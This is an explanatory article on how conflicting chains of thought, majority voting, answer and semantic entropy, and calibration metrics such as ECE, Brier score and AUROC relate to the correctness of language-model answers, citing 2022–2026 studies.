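# Uncertainty in the Reasoning of Language Models: What Conflicting Chains and Trees of Thought Reveal

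## Reasoning paths and what counts as useful uncertainty

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models write out some reasoning before answering a hard question. This reasoning is called the trace, or chain of thought, and the trace and its final answer together form a reasoning path. When a model works through the same question many times, its paths often conflict: they try different methods, split at some step, and sometimes end in different answers.

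Uncertainty quantification tries to attach a trustworthy level of confidence to a model's output. Its researchers treat conflict between reasoning paths as evidence. If ten paths end in seven different answers to a sum, at least six of those answers are wrong. It is less obvious what to conclude when nine of the ten agree, or when a single path changes course halfway.

### How one question yields many paths

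At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates this stage from decoding, in which a rule picks one token from the distribution. The rule matters a good deal when the distribution is flat, with probability spread over many tokens, and less when it is peaked, with nearly all the probability on one or two. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

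The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leaders. With scores z and temperature τ, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

When a model samples from two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token gets 73% of the probability at temperature τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and 62% at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Small chances of choosing a different token add up over a long trace. If the most likely token had a 99% probability at each of 600 steps, a sampled run would still depart from the greedy text somewhere more than 99% of the time.

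Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects accuracy. They gave coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions to four small and mid-sized models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Accuracy on nearly every question followed one of two curves. In the first, the model always solves the question at temperature zero and solves it less often as the temperature rises. In the second, it never solves the question at zero, does best at some positive temperature and then declines. So at temperature zero, repeated runs give the same answer whether it is right or wrong, provided nothing else in the system adds randomness.

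How much paths disagree therefore depends partly on the sampling settings, which vary between experiments. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran one model at temperature 1.0 and two others at 0.6, following the developers' recommendations. An agreement rate of 80% may not mean the same thing at both temperatures.

All three of those models are reasoning models, trained to write a long trace before answering. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. One of the three, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, learned instead from traces written by a larger reasoning model. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per path.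 A model can propose and abandon several answers in a trace that long, so some of the conflict that would otherwise appear only between paths may occur within a single path.

The best-known use of repeated paths is majority voting, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method prompts the model to reason before answering, samples m paths at a positive temperature, and returns the answer a that maximises the count Σ_i 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the final answer of path i. The vote does not use the reasoning that led to each answer. With 40 paths per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The winning answer's share of the votes can also serve as a confidence score. Tree-of-thoughts methods instead compare partial paths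 before any has reached an answer.

### Three quantities under one name

"Uncertainty" can refer to the spread of a model's final answers when it answers the same question repeatedly, the chance that a given answer is wrong, or the model's internal confidence, meaning how committed it is to an answer at some point in its reasoning. Researchers estimate internal confidence from token probabilities, activations or forced early answers. Anyone with access to a model can estimate the spread by sampling. The chance of error is harder to estimate because it depends on the world as well as on the model, and a single answer is either right or wrong. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that real data normally supply one observed outcome per case, so researchers can check a stated probability only over groups of cases.

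A model's sampled answers can have zero measured spread and still be wrong. The clearest case is what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error, in which fifteen sampled answers and the greedy answer all mean the same thing and are wrong.

A model's sampled answers to a question can vary widely even when the model is nearly certain of the answer token in individual samples. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from a small Qwen model on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Among the samples that disagreed with their question's most common answer, the median sample favoured its answer letter over the best alternative by at least 20.4 nats (natural-log units) at the point of writing it, which is odds of roughly 700 million to one. This result comes from one small model without reasoning training.

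A model can also be fairly confident partway through its reasoning in an answer it doesn't end up giving. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence, forced an immediate answer and recorded its probability. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b often passed through guesses with an average probability of 0.69 that it later abandoned. They kept only traces in which the reasoning made a real difference, so the pattern may not hold on easy questions.

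A separate question is whether the wording of a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, which is called faithfulness. In one DeepSeek-R1 example in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's activations) assigned over 90% probability to option B before the trace had begun. The trace then went through all four options three times.

Mixing up these quantities causes practical problems. Entropy is a standard measure of spread that is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome, and it can be computed over either the sampled final answers or the tokens. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested both versions as predictors of correctness on eight models. Entropy over eight sampled answers worked well for every model. Entropy over the answer tokens ranged from fairly good to worse than guessing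 within a single model, depending on the benchmark. Bahuguna found a related problem when averaging entropy over a whole trace of about 600 tokens. The average mostly measured how fluent the prose was, because the answer token was a small part of it.

### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Even a wide spread of answers does not show that the model lacks knowledge. The traditional distinction is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what is being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data can improve on a 50% forecast of heads.

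Questions in ordinary language fit this division poorly. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) replaces it with three sources of uncertainty: gaps in the model's knowledge, questions with several valid answers, and questions too vague to answer. A request to name a desert animal, for example, has many valid answers. If N of them are equally likely, each has probability 1/N, and a score based on that probability gives an uncertainty of log N even though every answer is correct. When a question is vague, the model often settles on one reading and answers it consistently, so it looks confident when it should have asked what the user meant. Vagueness is not irreducible either, because the user can clarify the question.

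The evidence comes from 539 sets of matched questions, each with a single-answer, a several-answer and an ambiguous version. The study scored sixteen uncertainty methods by how well they picked out bad answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is the ideal order. Averaged over five models, every method did worse when the uncertainty came from more than missing knowledge. The score for confidence that the model states in words fell most, from 0.61 on single-answer questions to 0.26 on those with several valid answers. The main experiments left out reasoning models, but a smaller test on two of them showed the same decline.

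One practical way to find out why a model's answers disagree is to clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second model to read several responses to each question and label the source of their disagreement. Clarification greatly reduced disagreement on questions labelled "ambiguous" but did little when the label was missing knowledge. The source matters because it affects what the model should do next. If it lacks knowledge, it should look something up or decline to answer, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification. If several answers are valid, it can give one of them.

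### How to grade a confidence score

Suppose each question has one right answer and some method assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer the model gives. We might want two different things from these numbers.

One criterion for useful uncertainty is calibration. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

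The other is discrimination, which means that right answers should score above wrong ones, whatever the scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here are six answers, with a second set of scores made by subtracting 0.2 from each confidence.

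| Answer | Outcome | Confidence | Squared error | Shifted confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 3 | right | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. Answer 1 ties with answer 2 and beats the other two wrong answers, for 2.5 points. Answer 3 loses to answer 2 and beats the other two, for 2 points. Answer 4 loses to answer 2, ties with answer 5 and beats answer 6, for 1.5 points. The total is 6 out of 9, so AUROC is about 0.67. The squared errors of the original scores add up to 1.54 across the six answers, so the Brier score is about 0.26.

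The original scores are overconfident because they average 0.7, but only half the answers are right. With the three highest scores in one bin and the three lowest in another, ECE is 0.20. After the shift, ECE is exactly zero and the Brier score falls to about 0.22. AUROC stays at 6/9 because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. Any other rescaling that preserves the order and the ties would also leave AUROC unchanged.

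The ECE of zero makes the shifted scores look better calibrated than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If each distinct confidence value has its own bin, ECE is 0.20 again. Calibration is also easy to achieve without distinguishing between answers. A method that reported 0.5 for all six answers would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than that of the original scores, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. Dai and colleagues make the general point that always reporting the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the individual case.

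Del and colleagues chose AUROC because a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and the winning answer's share of a vote among K paths can take only a few values. With two paths, that share is either one half or one.

AUROC can also mislead in multiple-choice tests, because some right answers are lucky guesses that no signal from the model could identify. Althoubi calculates that this limited the best attainable AUROC to about 0.74, rather than 1, for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that got 38.6% right on four-option science questions. The AUROC of 0.61 for agreement between its samples was therefore better than it looks.

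A system that may decline to answer can use the ranking to decide which questions to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the aim is a low error rate among those. Answering all six questions above gives full coverage and a 50% error rate. Answering only when confidence is at least 0.8 halves the coverage and lowers the error rate to one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brings the error rate back to 50%, because one of the two most confident answers is wrong. Plotting error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

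An operator can make exactly the same choices with the shifted scores, but only by knowing to move the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. This problem occurs in practice. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on Gemma models and applied it to the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI. The ranking held up reasonably well, but ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo itself. A threshold chosen on one family of models could badly mislead an operator using another.

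A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones does not guarantee better decisions either. Althoubi also used confidence signals to weight the votes in majority voting, across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. Several signals ranked answers well, but no combination significantly beat the plain vote, mostly because the weights almost never changed the winner. The same signals might still help a system decide when to decline, but that use needs its own test. So a signal from reasoning paths is useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones and improves a decision about whether to answer, decline, sample again or ask what the user meant.

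## Agreement between sampled answers

The easiest signal to collect from repeated reasoning paths is how often their final answers match. The argument for trusting it is that an uncertain model spreads its probability over several answers, so its samples disagree. If the samples agree, the argument goes, the model is certain and its answer is probably right.

If being unsure means having a spread-out answer distribution, then enough samples will show that a model is unsure, almost by definition. The claim that a sure model is probably right is empirical. When most of a model's sampled answers agree, the shared answer could usually be correct for some models and questions but not for others. Wang and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that correct reasoning, even when it takes different routes, tends to agree on a final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. The intuition is that a sum has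 one right answer, while mistakes in different places usually lead to different wrong ones.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out how scattered the errors must be for agreement to guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question a very large number of times, and the most popular wrong answer makes up no more than 1/L of all the wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can make up more than 1/L of all the answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If the errors split evenly three ways, L is 3 and a share above one third is enough. If the errors are all the same, L is 1 and even a 99% share doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

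They estimated L for three models that read charts, using the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The median was between 1.33 and 1.50 depending on the model, which puts the threshold between 67% and 75%. For half of those questions, the safe threshold would be higher. Calculating L requires knowing the right answer, so an operator can measure it only on questions with an answer key and hope that new questions are similar.

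### Four ways to measure agreement

Say a model answers a question ten times and gives 12 six times, 15 three times and 20 once. The vote share is the fraction of samples that gave the most common answer, here 0.6. Answer entropy is

H = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the fraction of samples that gave answer a. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total of 0.90 nats. Entropy would be zero if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. The number of distinct answers is 3. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs of samples that match. Ten samples make 45 pairs, of which 15 are pairs of 12s and 3 are pairs of 15s, so pairwise agreement is 18/45, or 0.4.

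Here is the same case next to two others in which the leading answer also gets six votes.

| Measure | Split 6–3–1 | Split 6–4 | Split 6–1–1–1–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Distinct answers | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The leading answer has the same vote share in all three cases, but the 6–4 split looks the most certain on all the other measures. This is odd if we want to know whether the leading answer is really the one the model is most likely to give, because an answer with four votes could easily win the next ten samples, while any of four answers with one vote each would be much less likely to.

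Ten samples give only a rough estimate of an answer's long-run share. If an answer wins 6 of 10 samples, the standard error of its vote share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so its long-run share might be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

Vote share also tends to run high in small samples, because chance affects which answer wins. If a model is split exactly evenly between two answers, its true top share is 0.5, but its measured vote share averages 0.75 with two samples, 0.69 with five and 0.62 with ten. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that some bias of this kind remains at every finite sample size unless the model always gives the same answer. Because the bias changes with sample size, vote shares from experiments with different numbers of samples are not directly comparable. Pairwise agreements are, because their average is always the chance that two fresh samples match, which is 0.5 for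 the evenly split model however many samples we draw.

### Answers in free text

All four measures need a rule for when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and option letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in 2024 as a detector of made-up answers. It works as follows:

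1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model or a classifier trained on entailment usually makes that judgement.
3. Work out each group's share, either by counting its answers or by adding up the probabilities that the model gave them.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups instead of the individual answers.

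Suppose someone asks a model what causes the tides, and five samples give "the Moon's gravity", "the gravitational pull of the Moon", "the Moon pulling on the oceans", "the gravity of the Moon and the Sun" and "the wind". These are five different strings, so their entropy is 1.61 nats. If the first four count as one meaning, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

One of the first four answers mentions the Sun. It entails that the Moon's gravity plays a part, but the other three don't entail anything about the Sun, so a strict judge would put it in a group of its own. Semantic entropy would then rise to 0.95, nearly doubling the measured uncertainty even though the model's answers haven't changed.

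A method that needs less computation turns each answer into a vector and groups the vectors that point in similar directions. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, specifies such a rule for free text, based on the words in each answer and a similarity threshold of 0.85. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, prefer two-way entailment because vector methods can place contradictory claims close together. For example, "The Moon causes the tides" and "the Moon does not cause the tides" share almost all their words.

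### Early evidence that agreement tracks accuracy

Wang and colleagues designed majority voting to improve accuracy, and its use as a measure of confidence was a by-product. On grade-school mathematics, they found that the percentage of paths agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole path, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B gave its paths such similar probabilities that the weights barely changed accuracy, which was 74.1% with them and 74.4% without.

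Agreement also means little if the paths were unlikely to differ anyway. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations and so produces similar paths. Voting over ten sampled paths from a 20-billion-parameter model gave the right answer to 25.3% of a set of algebra questions, compared with 21.2% for voting over ten beam-search paths.

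In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement works as a calibrated confidence score. They drew 16 samples per question from models in the Mistral and LLaMA2 families. They compared vote share with the average token probability over the reasoning path and with the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to label its own answer true or false. On grade-school mathematics with the instruction-tuned Mixtral model, vote share had a much better Brier score (0.086, where lower is better) than the true-or-false method (0.198) or average token probability (0.252). Eight samples worked about as well as sixteen.

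The results for expected calibration error were more mixed. For the Mixtral model without instruction tuning, the true-or-false method had a lower error than vote share (0.070 versus 0.173), even though vote share had the better Brier score. The researchers attributed this to the true-or-false confidences clustering in a few bins, where errors can cancel out.

They also tried a score based on the number of distinct answers, 1 − C/N for C distinct answers in N samples. It did well when the model could answer with any number. It did badly on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, where its calibration error with Mistral-7B was 0.331, against 0.091 for vote share. With five options and 16 samples, the score can't fall below about 0.69, even when the samples include all five answers.

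More recent commercial models show a similar link between agreement and accuracy. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, without telling them to reason step by step. Their paper, *When Models Hesitate*, was presented at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the majority answer was wrong in 9.5% of those. When the answers disagreed, the majority answer was wrong in 61.6% of cases. All five answers agreed in 40 of the 101 errors, so checking for disagreement cannot catch them.

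Those totals make the signal look stronger than it was on ordinary questions. The prompts included 30 instructions, such as listing three colours in a fixed format. For these, the researchers compared samples by whether each output followed the rule, which was also the test of whether it was correct. AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, but anyone who can run that test can find the failures without measuring agreement. AUROC was 0.680 on mathematics problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions.

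Arana and colleagues recommend declining to answer when entropy is above a threshold. They report that with any threshold up to 0.5, the system answers 81.0% of prompts and gets 90.5% of those right. With only five samples, the smallest possible disagreement, four against one, has an entropy of just over 0.5, so all of these thresholds accept only unanimous answers. A threshold of 0.6 also accepts four-to-one splits, and accuracy falls to 84.2%. Those figures imply that the majority was right in a little under half of the four-to-one splits.

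They also report that semantic entropy did no better than plain answer entropy. But their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact matching after tidying up the format, so the comparison does not test whether grouping answers by meaning helps.

### Agreement when the traces are long

Most of this evidence comes from models that write short traces or none. Del and colleagues provide the main test on reasoning models, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other technical subjects and six in the humanities and related fields. For each question they collected ten paths, each with an answer and the model's stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew two, five or eight of the ten and calculated how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

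They compared vote share, the average stated confidence of the paths that gave the winning answer, and the plain average of these two scores. The table gives AUROC averaged over models and tasks. Vote share starts at two samples because it is always 1 for a single sample.

| Subject | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
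| | Vote share | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Both combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other technical | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Both combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Both combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

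Vote share scored lower than stated confidence in every row of averages, though the gap narrowed. Some of its deficit at two samples is unavoidable, since two paths can only agree or disagree, which leaves a huge number of ties. Their agreement is still useful information. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, vote share's AUROC of 0.661 means that the two paths agreed about 32 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

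The averages also have exceptions. Vote share beat stated confidence on law at every sample size, and had narrowly passed it on physics and engineering by eight samples. It was far ahead on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, with 0.826 against 0.672 at two samples.

The most practical finding is that two samples scored on both agreement and stated confidence beat eight samples scored on either one alone, in all three subject groups. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. A disagreement between the two samples lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence, so agreeing pairs rank above disagreeing ones unless their stated confidences are very far apart. The exact weighting barely mattered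 as long as both signals had some weight.

Del and colleagues report a gain of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale in mathematics, but that figure compares two samples with one. Compared with stated confidence from two samples, the gain is 10.8 points in mathematics and about 4.5 in the other groups. They conclude that the signals complement each other best in mathematics, the main subject of reasoning models' reinforcement learning. Much of the difference between mathematics and the other groups comes from AIME, which has only 60 questions but makes up a third of the mathematics average. The gain was 22.3 points on AIME, compared with 4.4 on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 5.8 on grade-school problems. Without AIME, the two-sample gain in mathematics is close to the gain in the other groups.

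Del and colleagues suggest that agreement may be a weaker signal in a reasoning model because a long trace may already have resolved some of the uncertainty. The model can weigh and drop several answers before it settles on one, and a vote over final answers doesn't count the ones it dropped.

An idealised case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model with short traces gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, so two samples match 52% of the time. If each long trace amounts to 25 independent short attempts followed by a majority vote, the favoured answer comes out 85% of the time and two samples match 74% of the time. Agreement rises this much whether the favoured answer is right or wrong, so when the model favours a wrong answer, its samples agree on the error more often.

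Real traces are not 25 independent attempts, but one comparison fits the general idea. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology, using the same total number of tokens for each. Vote share was markedly weaker with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the number of samples and the kinds of error also change with reasoning effort. A long trace also clearly doesn't remove all the uncertainty, or a second sample would not have improved on stated confidence as much as it did.

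### The same answer for conflicting reasons

Vote share and semantic entropy depend only on the paths' final answers. Paths that reach the same answer may differ harmlessly. One problem from Wang and colleagues asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. One path subtracted both distances from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got 25, and the second path is a useful check on the first.

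Other matching answers rest on reasons that contradict each other or are bad. *GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laptop with 2% battery, an available charger and a user who needs to keep working. Three of five paths said that the user should first lower the screen brightness. Two of them invented a danger in charging a nearly empty battery, and the third never explained why dimming the screen was better than plugging in. The other two paths chose the charger for similar, sensible reasons, but a majority vote picks the wrong answer.

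Revalor and colleagues use a standard identity to show what the vote leaves out. If Z is a reasoning path and Y is its final answer, then

H(Z) = H(Y) + H(Z | Y)

The total spread of the paths is the spread of the answers, H(Y), plus the spread of the reasoning among paths with the same answer, H(Z | Y). Majority voting doesn't measure the spread of the reasoning. If ten paths all give the answer 12, five by one method and five by another, H(Y) is zero and H(Z | Y) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

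The identity proves that the traces contain extra variation, but not that this variation is related to correctness. If every difference in wording counts as a new path, nearly every sampled trace is unique. Even after grouping by meaning, the cyclist's two valid methods add to H(Z | Y) just as two contradictory arguments would.

Shukla and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their proposed measure of agreement among traces. They take the traces that support the winning answer, break each one into separate claims, and line up the claims of every two traces at the lowest possible cost. Matching a claim c with a claim c′ costs

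1 − ½[p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

where p(c ⇒ c′) is an entailment model's probability that c implies c′. A claim with no partner costs 1. The measure is one minus the average normalised cost over all pairs of traces. It will penalise contradictions, but it will also penalise a second valid method whose intermediate steps have no counterpart in the first. Counting only the claims that contradict each other would be closer to what we want to know.

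Agreement in the reasoning may add information to agreement in the answers. Revalor and colleagues turned traces into graphs of steps and measured how much the graphs differed. They compared these differences with the faithfulness of the reasoning (for example, whether the model needed the whole trace to reach its answer), not with error. Greater differences were associated with lower faithfulness in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but only two of the correlations were stronger than −0.3, and each dataset contributed only 20 questions.

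*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared steps help to choose the right answer. The method merges equivalent steps from 12 traces into one graph, gives a step more weight when more traces contain it and when its supporting steps are also well supported, and selects the answer with the most weight. When all 12 traces came from the same model, the method was right on 101 questions that majority voting got wrong, and wrong on 72 that majority voting got right. Across about 6,500 attempts at questions by four models, that net gain of 29 is less than half a percentage point. The extra information was mostly useful in close votes. When traces from the four models were mixed, the method was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice between tied answers. The method used about four times as many tokens as majority voting.

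The best evidence on prediction comes from Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*. They drew five solutions per question from each of five models and had each model judge which was better in pairs of its own solutions. Each round used four comparisons, just enough to link all five solutions, and produced a ranking. They ran five rounds with different random pairings to see whether the ranking was stable. The idea is that a model's preferences among the solutions might shift from round to round even when all five give the same wrong answer.

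They count a question as unreliable if any of its five answers is wrong, so when a question has one right answer, any disagreement makes it unreliable by definition. Answer entropy gets those cases right automatically, which is why its AUROC is a perfect 1.00 for several models on competition problems. This doesn't mean that entropy predicts error perfectly in ordinary use.

Under the same definition, answer entropy can fail only on unanimous questions, because it is zero whether all five answers are right or all five are wrong. If adding the model's rankings of its own solutions raises AUROC above that of entropy alone, the rankings must be separating unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones. On synthetic arithmetic problems, adding the rankings raised AUROC from 0.948 to as much as 0.998 for Amazon Nova Premier and from 0.899 to as much as 0.929 for DeepSeek R1, but made no difference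 for gpt-oss-20b. So on arithmetic, some models' judgements of their own solutions contain information about error that the final answers lack.

The judgements seem to matter. When Chaudhury and colleagues replaced them with random choices on the arithmetic problems, the average AUROC of one of the two ranking measures fell from 0.886 to 0.566. But an unstable ranking is not the same as contradictory reasoning. The method requires 20 comparisons per question in addition to the five solutions, and its usefulness depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where questions mostly call for looking up and connecting facts, the models showed almost no preference among their solutions, and adding the rankings to answer entropy made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 worse at selecting which questions to answer.

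## Agreement on a wrong answer

Drawing more samples can't expose a wrong answer that a model favours, because a vote over many samples selects the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question with probability 0.35, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and various other answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 35% of the time. A vote over ten samples does slightly better, at about 36%, because the other answers almost never win. But as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the more probable wrong answer usually wins. A vote over 100 samples is right about 13% of the time, and a vote over 400 about 1%.

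Bahuguna compared voting over 64 samples with taking a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because many of the losses were small. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, voting can lower its expected accuracy on that question by at most 5 points, but if it gets a question right 40% of the time, voting can raise it by up to 60.

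High agreement among samples did not reliably indicate that the most common answer was right. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama was less accurate on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least, though its accuracy was close to chance at every level of agreement.

### Where the jury theorem breaks down

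The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies its formula to sampled answers. If each of N samples is independently right with probability p, and N is odd, then

P(majority right) = Σ_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. When p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. When p is below one half, the same formula goes to zero.

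Voting fails when the model's probabilities favor a wrong answer, because all the samples are drawn from those same probabilities. Dependence between samples is not the cause. For any given question the samples are independent, since the model draws each path afresh and no path affects another.

A model might answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly every time and give a wrong answer to each of the other 30, repeating that question's wrong answer in every sample. Its average accuracy is 70%, and with p = 0.7 the formula predicts that a vote of eleven samples will be right 92% of the time. But the vote is right 70% of the time however many samples we draw, because p is 1 on some questions and 0 on the others. The theorem requires p to be above one half on each question, which a good average doesn't guarantee.

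The condition is looser when a question has more than two possible answers. The true answer then only has to be more probable than each wrong one, which is easier when the errors are spread across many wrong answers, as Khanbayov and Kurban's threshold also implies.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a majority vote into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of samples, and is the only part that more samples reduce. The other is a bias in the model's most likely answer, which the paper says we generally can't identify without outside information about what is correct.

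### An audit of 265,000 samples

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined how often high agreement is wrong, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected. The participants ran three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 model on GPQA Diamond and AIME competition problems, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: the nano and mini models, the mini model with and without instructions to reason step by step, or the mini model and the full gpt-4.1.

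Ding used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well vote share tracked the correctness of the majority answer. This correlation is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. It was positive in all twelve combinations of benchmark and condition but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. A rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome usually can't reach 1, so these values slightly understate how well vote share tracked correctness. Ignoring ties, they correspond to an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85.

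Here are the results on GPQA Diamond. The row for the mini model without reasoning instructions comes from its comparison with the full gpt-4.1.

| Model | Average vote share | Majority wrong, all questions | Cases with vote share of at least 0.8 | Majority wrong in those cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
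| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

Samples from the full gpt-4.1 agreed with each other the most, but the model was no more accurate than the mini model. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%), compared with 52% across all questions. An operator who accepted only these high-agreement answers would have gained almost nothing. The same rule would have lowered the mini model's error rate from 48% to 36%.

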